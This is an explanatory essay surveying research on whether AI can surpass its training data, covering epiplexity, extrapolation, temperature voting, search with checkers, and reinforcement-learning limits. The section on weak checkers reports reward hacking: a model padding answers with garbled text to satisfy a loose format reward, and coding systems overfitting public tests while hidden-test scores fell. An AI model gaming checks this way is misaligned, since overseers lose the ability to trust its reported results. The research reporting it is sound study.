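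In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think pretraining on human data can take a model past human intelligence, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. They accept that someone could reasonably conclude the opposite. Their example, from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is a murder mystery that names the criminal near the end. To predict the name, a model has to work out from the clues who did it. The author may have picked the murderer first and so never had to solve the mystery.

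Finzi and colleagues also built a small artificial example. A short program generates a sequence of 512 symbols using a random table that lists how likely each of eight symbols is to follow each of the others. The program then hides part of the table and gives a language model the rest. To predict the sequence, the model must read the visible probabilities from the table and estimate the hidden ones from the symbols so far. The model learned to do both and reached the lowest loss theoretically possible, although the program that generated the data did no estimation.

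Ordinary text has the same feature. Chemists measure the melting points they report, so a model that predicted those numbers well would have captured something about chemicals as well as about chemists. A perfect predictor of all scientific papers would have to predict the results of experiments before reading them, which is far beyond any person's ability. The equation is correct, but its target is much higher than "human level". No real model comes close to that target, and we can't tell from the equation where real models stop.

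The argument still partly applies when someone asks the model to write something new. If they ask for a proof of a famous open problem, the most likely continuation in human text is a flawed attempt or a remark that the problem is open. A model might be able to do better and still not do so, because it has learned to continue text as people would.

### What processing can and cannot add

The information argument rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X some data about it, and Y anything that someone computes from X, such as the weights of a trained model. Then

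I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a blurred photograph of a number plate makes a 3 and an 8 look identical. No software can recover the digit from the photograph. If a program produces a crisp 8, it has guessed. Kolmogorov complexity obeys a similar rule, since the output of a program can't be more complex than the program and its input together, give or take a constant.

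These results limit what a model can learn from its training data. If nothing in that data bears on the mass of an undiscovered particle, the model can't work out the mass, and neither could a physicist with only the same data.

Much of what people discover, however, is already determined by what they know. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and it determines which two. By the standard measure, someone who knows the product gains no information by learning that the primes are 89 and 97. A 600-digit product also determines its prime factors, yet they can stay unknown for decades. Similarly, every theorem a mathematician proves was already implicit in the axioms. The standard measures count such discoveries as no new information because they are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power.

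Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited power. Take some data X and a time limit T. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, find the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. The length of P* is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure the observer can extract, and the second term measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has almost no epiplexity because a tiny program predicts it, and coin tosses have almost none because they have no structure to find. Finzi and colleagues estimated that text has more epiplexity than records of chess games, which have more than images. Over 99% of the information in their image data was unpredictable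 pixel detail.

By this measure, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. They tested three equally short rules, applying each one 48 times to a row of 64 cells and training language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned what little there was to learn. Under rule 30, the final row was effectively random to the models, and they made no progress. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the models kept improving and extracted a lot of structure.

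The travelling patterns appear nowhere in rule 54. An observer with enough computation to run the rule step by step wouldn't need them, and in a related experiment the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly once a model had that much computation. An observer with less computation has to learn the patterns instead. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a larger example. The rules of chess and the learning method are both short, but the trained network contains megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

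Still, some structure takes too much computation for a model to learn, even when the task requires it. When Finzi and colleagues hid a few of the starting cells under rule 30, the computation a model needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

More structure does not always mean more useful structure. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the moves harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models were clearly better than the moves-first models at judging who was ahead in a position, but only about as good at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task. The information argument therefore does not prove that nothing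 new can come out of old data, but how much comes out depends on the data, the task and the computation available.

### Inside and outside the data

According to the interpolation argument, a language model is reliable only on cases that fall between its training examples. Similarly, someone who has measured how far a spring stretches under weights of 1 to 5 kilograms can safely estimate the stretch at 3.5 kilograms, but not at 50, where the spring may break.

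"Between" is usually defined using the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Interpolation means making predictions for points inside the hull, and extrapolation means making them for points outside it.

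Real data have far more than two dimensions. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, three for each pixel. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that interpolation almost never happens with so many dimensions. It cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200.

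This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds more than 99% of the volume. Nearly every point is therefore extreme in some direction.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same thing in three standard image collections. They described each picture by features from a trained neural network and checked whether new pictures fell within the hull of the training pictures. With 10 features chosen at random, 90% to 95% of the new pictures did. With 30 features, 14%, 0% and 1% did in the three collections. Networks classify such pictures very well, so a picture being outside the hull doesn't mean a model will fail on it.

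This doesn't mean that models extrapolate well in the sense sceptics care about. The new pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, and a new photograph of a cat lies outside the hull mostly because it is a new photograph. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images fall outside the training hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". Falling outside the hull is a poor test of extrapolation in the sceptics' sense, because recognising another cat and founding a new science would both count.

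A model may be able to go beyond what people already know if it has found the rule behind its data. Suppose the examples come from y = x², with x between −1 and 1. A model that has found the rule will correctly answer 100 when x is 10, but one that has fitted a flexible curve to the same points may be wrong by thousands, even though it fits the examples equally well. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives conditions under which extrapolation is provably stable for some functions of infinitely many variables, with an error that shrinks as a power law. In one dimension, a method must give up much faster convergence within the data to be stable. In infinitely many dimensions this loss can be smaller, which the paper calls a "blessing of high dimensionality". But the proof needs assumptions about the function, and nobody knows whether anything similar holds for extrapolating from existing science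 to new discoveries.

### The Novelty Horizon

The interpolation argument also has a more sweeping recent version. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, define a boundary that they think language models cannot reliably cross. A task lies beyond it if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The task needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
2. The task depends on causal relationships that the model's learned correlations do not encode.
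3. The task needs information that first appeared after the training data end.

They add that larger models, more data and better prompts would not help, because the limit comes from training a model to predict text.

Kimuya and colleagues tested only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on data from one electrical circuit. Diodes in the circuit limit the voltage during a deliberate short circuit so that a sensor can safely record ten minutes of data. The researchers asked the model to write a program that would generate such data. One version of the prompt included only the basic voltages and currents, and another described the whole procedure. In a parallel test, the model produced the numbers directly. The researchers compared the results with real measurements from one of their earlier studies.

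The paper's most striking result concerns Ohm's law, which says that voltage divided by current should equal the resistance listed in the same row. The two values typically differed by about 0.006 ohms in the real data, but by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is rounding error. Kimuya and colleagues take this as proof that the model did not treat voltage and current as separate, noisy measurements.

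It doesn't prove that, because the prompt asked for a "computed" resistance. If a program divides voltage by current, repeating the division gives the same number, however noisy the readings are. According to the paper's appendix, the typical generated code adds independent noise to voltage and current before dividing them.

Other failures are real mistakes about how the circuit behaves. When the model was given the full procedure, its program kept the voltage below 0.3 volts, whereas the real circuit's voltage stayed above that. The generated readings also had far more outliers than a real sensor produces. But Kimuya and colleagues judge the data partly by a formula they derived for the circuit, and that formula is a questionable benchmark. By one standard measure, it fits their own real data slightly worse than a flat line at the average voltage would.

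Even a sound experiment of this size couldn't support such a general conclusion. Kimuya and colleagues chose a circuit that they believe meets all three conditions, so the test can't separate their effects. They assert that the task lies outside the hull of the training data but did not measure the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues' result suggests that many tasks models do well also lie outside it. The condition about causes is close to circular, because the main sign that a relationship is missing from the model is that the model fails. The framework also predicts decent performance inside the horizon, but the data from the guided program were wrong even though they fell entirely in the low-voltage range, which Kimuya and colleagues count as inside.

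The condition about dates is true but applies to everyone. An engineer learns how a new circuit behaves by building and measuring it, and needing those measurements doesn't make the engineer unoriginal. Kimuya and colleagues expect that a language model connected to a circuit simulator would do better at familiar kinds of problem, but they would no longer call it a pure language model. On that reading, the horizon limits a network working alone, while the current paradigm includes tools. They are also more careful in their conclusion than in their abstract. They report strong limitations under the stated conditions and say they are not claiming that language models can never generate novel data.

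### Extrapolation that the context directs

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a more moderate view in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They reject both the idea that language models merely repeat likely words and the idea that they have developed advanced general reasoning. If a prompt contains the sums 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, followed by 8 + 3, a language model answers 12, even though 11 would almost always come next in its training data. The model has picked up from the two examples that every answer is one too high.

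Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues call this context-directed extrapolation. The prompt selects something relevant that the model learned in training, and the model extends it to the new case. The example also shows a gap in the perfect-predictor argument. Minimising the loss determines what a model does in contexts that occur in the data, but users can write prompts that resemble nothing in the data. How the model responds to such prompts depends on which general patterns it learned.

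Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues rate language models on a scale from education research that runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. They place the models at understanding. To reach the next level, applying, a model would have to do something like what a linguist does when working out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language.

In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, people found a working plan for 78% of the problems, while GPT-4, the best of the models tested, found one for 35.6%. When the experimenters replaced words such as "blue block" with unrelated ones and left the puzzle otherwise unchanged, GPT-4's success rate fell to 0% without a worked example and 2% with one. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

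The view is also hard to refute. Whenever a model solves a new problem, someone can reply that it extrapolated from something similar, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues want a test to exclude both memory and extrapolation before they will credit a model with applying what it knows. A human linguist would struggle to pass such a test, because the work depends on knowing other languages. Still, their prediction is more plausible than the Novelty Horizon's. If they are right, performance should decline gradually as tasks get further from the training data, rather than stop at a fixed limit, and more training alone should not remove the problem. Experiments are needed to measure how steep the decline is.

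### Outperforming the people it imitates

A model can outperform the people it learned from without extrapolating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the text of games, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. None was given the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The first two models played at a level of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players in its training data.

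The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest answers. If the model has learned probability p for an answer, it gives that answer with probability

p^(1/τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all possible answers)

At temperature τ = 1, the model reproduces the frequencies it learned. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting it can't beat the best of its experts at this temperature, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the experts.

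Suppose thousands of experts answer questions that have two options, and each expert is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. About 60% of them choose the right option on every question, so the model learns a 60/40 split. At τ = 0.25 the exponent is 4. Since 0.6⁴ is 0.1296 and 0.4⁴ is 0.0256, the model chooses the right option with probability 0.1296 / 0.1552, or about 84%. At τ = 0.1 the probability is about 98%. The model is therefore more accurate than any of the experts, who average 60%, even though it learned only from them.

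The result depends on the experts making different mistakes. Suppose that on some other question 70% of them share a misconception they picked up from the same textbook. The model now learns a 30/70 split, and lowering the temperature makes it worse:

| Temperature | Model is right when 60% of experts are right | Model is right when 30% of experts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
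| 0.25 | 84% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.02% |

Something similar may explain why the third chess model did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a stronger player who makes random blunders, which a vote removes. Players rated up to 1500 choose less varied moves in the same positions, so a vote has less to correct.

Voting also can't introduce a new concept. If no expert gives an answer, its probability in this idealised setting is zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The value of τ that removes blunders also nearly eliminates good ideas that few experts have. If one chemist in a thousand proposed, as Kekulé did, that benzene is a ring, and the other 999 agreed on an open chain, a model at τ = 0.25 would propose the ring about once in a trillion attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is no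 evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

In chess, however, most positions after about the fifteenth move are new, so there are no moves by past players to count as votes. The model must be carrying over what it learned from similar positions, and Zhang and colleagues' theory does not cover this kind of generalization.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went on to distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. One of these ways, voting, worked even when the experts were mostly wrong. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were scattered over many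 wrong answers, so the right answer usually still had the most support.

Where people share misconceptions, a model can instead benefit because people write more about what they know. Lawyers write most of the text about law, and cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography. A model that learns from both can answer questions across the two fields better than any one lawyer or cryptographer could. In Abreu and colleagues' simulation, this worked when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

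Both effects lift a model above each individual, but that isn't enough for superintelligence. An ASI has to outperform a large, well-coordinated group, which can get the same benefits by holding votes and sending legal questions to its lawyers.

The remaining route is to join facts that no single expert has put together. Suppose a botanist has written that a plant contains a certain compound, and a physician who has never heard of the plant has written that the compound lowers blood pressure. A model that has learned to chain such facts could infer that the plant may lower blood pressure, which nobody had known. Abreu and colleagues tested for this with questions that each required two facts from different experts. They argue that a model may learn to chain facts because one general method is simpler than memorising every combination. Such an answer could be new to humanity and useful, but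 it recombines facts already in the data. The botanist and the physician could find the same connection by talking to each other. A model's advantage is that it has read both, along with far more than any group of people could read and discuss in ten years.

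## Can trial and error with a checker take a model beyond its data?

In a mid-2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery", Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that a model trained only to imitate cannot do real science. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he borrowed an old joke about bad research papers, in which the work is both novel and good, but the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. When a generative model's output is good, the quality usually comes from the material it learned from, and the model has no way to check whether output that goes beyond that material is right.

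Sutton says that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing different options, testing them and keeping the ones that work. Evolution and scientists both do this. Generative models supply plenty of variation, but without evaluation a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". A model might correctly infer from two papers that a plant lowers blood pressure, but it might also make a hundred similar inferences that are wrong, and only testing would show which are right.

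Leading systems already use trial and error with a checker. Developers train them by reinforcement learning with checkers, and coding agents run their programs and read the error messages. Sutton agrees, and counts AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the coding agent Claude Code among systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery". His argument therefore applies much more to pretraining alone than to the current paradigm as a whole.

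Two parts of Sutton's argument still apply to current systems. People usually supply the evaluation, and The Decoder notes that nobody knows how far the loop of trial and error extends beyond games, programming and other testable tasks. Sutton also wants systems that never stop learning, but networks get most of their random variation at the start of training and can become worse at learning later. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he predicts that learning from experience will be much more powerful than learning from human data. He thinks superintelligence can be reached, since The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a lecture on how to reach it.

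### The loop in AlphaZero, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, with no human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network proposes promising moves.
2. A search looks ahead, mostly along moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far, but also along some it has hardly tried.
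3. The program plays the move the search prefers. It plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules decide the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

Training stores what worked in the network's weights, and the better network makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero started with random moves and ended up stronger than the best chess programs of its time, with a style of its own. Even when both sides play terribly, one of them usually wins, so self-play gives the program useful feedback from the beginning.

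FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, used a language model to write short programs. One of the problems it worked on generalises the card game Set, in which players look for certain matching triples. The game's 81 cards have four attributes, and the largest collection without a matching triple has 20 cards. With eight attributes there are 6,561 cards, and the largest such collection found before FunSearch had 496. The language model wrote functions that ranked the cards. A fixed program then added cards in that order, skipping any that would complete a triple, and scored each function by the number of cards collected. FunSearch stored the high-scoring functions and put some of them in later prompts for the model to improve. One function produced a collection of 512 cards. The model's weights never changed, so the stored functions were the system's only record of what had worked.

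AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the method to longer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models suggest changes to the code, and the system runs the changed programs and adds only the top-ranked correct ones to the database. The ranking also rewards variety, so that one early success does not crowd out all the other programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses, including data-centre scheduling and circuit design.

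We can't tell from a better score what kind of idea produced it. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar open systems. The most common edit was changing a number in the program. Edits that changed a program's structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Much of the search was therefore tuning numbers or restoring deleted code, although some runs found new structure.

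### What search can reach

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 50,000 attempts have about a 99% chance of including at least one success. At a thousand attempts a second, that takes less than a minute. If one attempt in a trillion succeeds, the same chance requires about five trillion attempts, which would take roughly 160 years at that speed.

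A checker can therefore pick out correct ideas that a vote would reject. In the earlier benzene example, a model at temperature 1 would propose the ring about once in a thousand attempts, so 5,000 attempts and a reliable checker would very probably find it. Kekulé's contemporaries had no such checker and had to weigh the ring against laboratory evidence.

Keeping partial improvements can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a solution needs four improvements and the model finds each with probability one in a thousand. The chance of finding all four in one attempt is one in a trillion. But if each improvement raises the score by itself, the program can keep it and look for the next, needing about 4,000 attempts on average. If the score rises only after the fourth improvement, this advantage disappears, as it did for the robot that had no way to measure its progress toward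 opening a coconut.

Search with fixed weights can find only ideas the model has a realistic chance of producing, either in one attempt or through a series of rewarded steps. Training might make other ideas more likely. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* by continuing to train an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on the problem they wanted to solve. The model made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and training updated its weights after every round.

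Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which favours safe answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed only one excellent answer, so they gave an attempt with score R the weight

e^(βR) / (the average of e^(βR) over all attempts)

where β sets how strongly training favours the best attempts. With β = 50, an attempt that scores 1.1 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores 1.0.

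The method beat the best known results on almost every problem it was tested on. For a type of calculation on one graphics chip, it produced a program that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On a problem of Paul Erdős's about dividing whole numbers into two sets, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924, set by AI, to 0.380876. The best human bound was 0.380927. A training run cost about $500.

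Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known. The Erdős result meets this definition by improving on the previous best by just over 0.01%, so such a discovery need not involve a new concept. Their method also relies on scores that rise gradually. With a checker that only returns pass or fail, the model learns nothing about what works until its first success.

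### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a yes-or-no reward for whether the answer is right. In a well-known test of what this training adds, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after it by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

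The comparison can reverse as k grows. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never, so its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model is very likely to solve both and averages about 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but the base models, which had not had reinforcement learning, overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing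 solutions more likely without adding new ones, and had made some rare solutions even rarer.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one collection. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

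Part of the explanation lies in how the training works. A common method, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and gives attempt i the learning signal

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the group's average reward, σ the spread of the rewards and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and so is every signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems with most to teach therefore teach nothing. AlphaZero mostly avoids this trap because its opponent is always as weak as it is.

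*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model must succeed before it learns, using a small puzzle world. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers trained small models on games in which players seldom switched in time, and then applied reinforcement learning.

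Runs tended to learn the switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won, and about 35 such groups gave a run an even chance. When the switch appeared in only one of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned it on the normal budget, and the model became even less likely to try it. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. An idea that seems out of reach may therefore only need more attempts, though the researchers estimated that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the budget for an even chance of being learned.

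In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other obstacles to change tools after repeated failure. Training can raise the chance of an action it has never rewarded if that action is part of a more general skill it has rewarded.

The disagreement with Yue and colleagues began in 2025, when *ProRL*, a paper on longer training, argued that models trained with reinforcement learning could solve problems that their base models failed even after many attempts. In an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether the base model could never produce such a solution or could produce it only rarely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, therefore trained a model from scratch on an artificial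 language whose rules they knew completely.

For example, the rules might allow a model to replace "dff" with "b", "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The word "dffae" then shrinks to "bae", "bc" and finally "a". The model had to reduce long words to a single symbol, but the hard problems needed more steps than the output limit allowed. The base model solved no problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine legal steps into shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts never appeared as single steps in pretraining.

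Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logical circuits. The trained model correctly used one shortcut in seven of nine test circuits, although nobody had demonstrated it and training had never required it. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model almost never produces. But the hard problems were hard because of the output limit. The model could already do the individual steps, and it learned to compress them.

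At a much larger scale, *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on a trillion-parameter model. Early in training, its pass@1024 rose, meaning it could solve more problems. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning first uncovers abilities left dormant by pretraining and then sharpens them, and that it cannot invent mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data. The curves support the two-phase account but do not establish the claim about concepts, because the researchers did not remove a concept from the data and test whether the model could reinvent it.

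Pass@k may also undervalue what a model learns. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid in which a base model wrote solutions to competition problems, but the trained model's choice was used wherever the two preferred a different next word or word fragment. These choices made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the training's gain at one attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models each solved about 61.5% of the problems, and the hybrid solved 67.5%. The hybrid's lead was statistically clear over the trained model but not over the base model. The training had apparently taught useful decisions, and the trained model's lack of variety hid some of their value.

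Agents that use tools may gain more, because they can obtain information the model doesn't have. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested questions in which one search depends on the result of another, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100. The trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. The net gain of four is weak evidence, because the trained model also gained three and lost three on mathematics, which its training had left out. *KARL* (2026) found a larger effect for a search agent, which did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones, so sixteen may be too few to show that KARL's base model couldn't.

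A teacher can also supply solutions that trial and error doesn't find. Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, gave it a teacher's worked solutions and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions adds abilities. This works well for a model behind the frontier, but a system being trained to surpass all human experts has no teacher who already knows the answers.

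Some of the dispute is about words. Even random typing would eventually produce any given proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so in a strict sense no model gains a new solution. If training raises a solution's chance from one in a trillion to one in ten, calling that "sharpening" is accurate but misses its practical importance. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a sensible middle position, arguing that reinforcement learning helps to create abilities when search, interaction or new information changes what the model can reach, and otherwise mostly reweights the abilities it already has. The experiments fit this view. They show models acquiring valuable new procedures made from familiar steps, but they do not show a model acquiring a basic concept that was missing from its training.

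### When the checker is weak or missing

The arithmetic of search so far has assumed a perfect checker. Programs that verify formal proofs come close, which is one reason mathematics was such a good field for AI in 2026. Suppose instead that a checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. If one attempt in 10,000 is right, the checker will pass about ten wrong answers for each right one. If one in a trillion is right, it will pass about a billion. More search therefore doesn't make up for a poor checker, and finding rarer ideas requires a better one.

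Training can also make the errors systematic, because it reinforces whatever the checker rewards. *Ring-Zero* reports that its model, when trained with a loose rule for answer format, learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. The problem stopped when the researchers rewarded only responses that ended properly. Pelleriti and colleagues found a subtler version in programming contests, where the systems improved their programs against public tests and the organisers judged them on hidden ones. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its result on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points.

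A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding answers alone was not enough to make a model's written reasoning checkable or its answer depend on that reasoning. Scientists often need the explanation as much as the answer. The choice of training method can help, though. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language, the reward did not depend on whether each step was legal. A model that imitated only its own successful attempts picked up many illegal shortcuts, while one trained with reinforcement learning, which also learned from its failures, picked up far fewer.

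As problems get harder, good checkers become harder to write. *Ring-Zero* reports that fixed rules could no longer reliably compare answers, so the researchers used another language model to compare each answer with a reference solution. But an open research problem has no reference solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that even with AlphaEvolve, experts worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid results. The people who decide what to measure therefore do some of the discovering in such projects.

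Where nobody can write a checker, people can judge the ideas, but slowly. An expert who needs an hour for each idea would take about 25 working years to judge 50,000. In one year the expert could judge about 2,000, so to have the same 99% chance of finding a correct idea, the model would have to be right about once in 400 attempts instead of once in 10,000.

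## Can AI systems form new concepts, or only combine old ones?

A checker or an expert can only choose among the ideas a system proposes. If the system never proposes that benzene is a ring, better judging won't help. Several writers doubt that current AI can propose ideas of this kind, but they disagree about what it lacks.

### Zahavy's missing "jump"

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who contributed to AlphaProof, makes the most detailed argument. Zahavy starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a general rule to a case. For example, if every mushroom in this wood is poisonous and this mushroom grew here, then it is poisonous. Induction draws a general rule from many cases, such as a hundred mushrooms from the wood that were all poisonous. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising,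 such as that the dog is ill because perhaps it ate a mushroom.

Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, since several reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. But he calls them "structurally incapable" of the abduction that science needs. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that the abduction he has in mind is inventing a cause for which no words exist yet. He accepts that language models can do the simpler kind a doctor does when matching symptoms to a known disease.

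His test case is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1907 Einstein already had the special theory, which covers only observers moving at constant velocity, and he wanted one that also covered acceleration. He realized that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. Similarly, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and he made this a principle of the new theory.

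In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the correct equations of general relativity but rejected them, wrongly believing that they did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein spent two years on a worse theory before he returned to the earlier approach. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks, and the last contained the final equations.

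Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do much of this. Given Einstein's principles, it might derive the equations and even catch the mistake that delayed him by two years. The difficulty is in finding the principles. Einstein could not have deduced them, because they were premises, and he had little data from which to infer them. Newton's law was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. They did not measure the bending of starlight by the Sun, which became the best-known confirmation of Einstein's theory, until after he had published. Machine learning works by reducing error, and there was almost no error to reduce. Zahavy expects that a learning system would have added something like Vulcan and kept the existing account of space and time.

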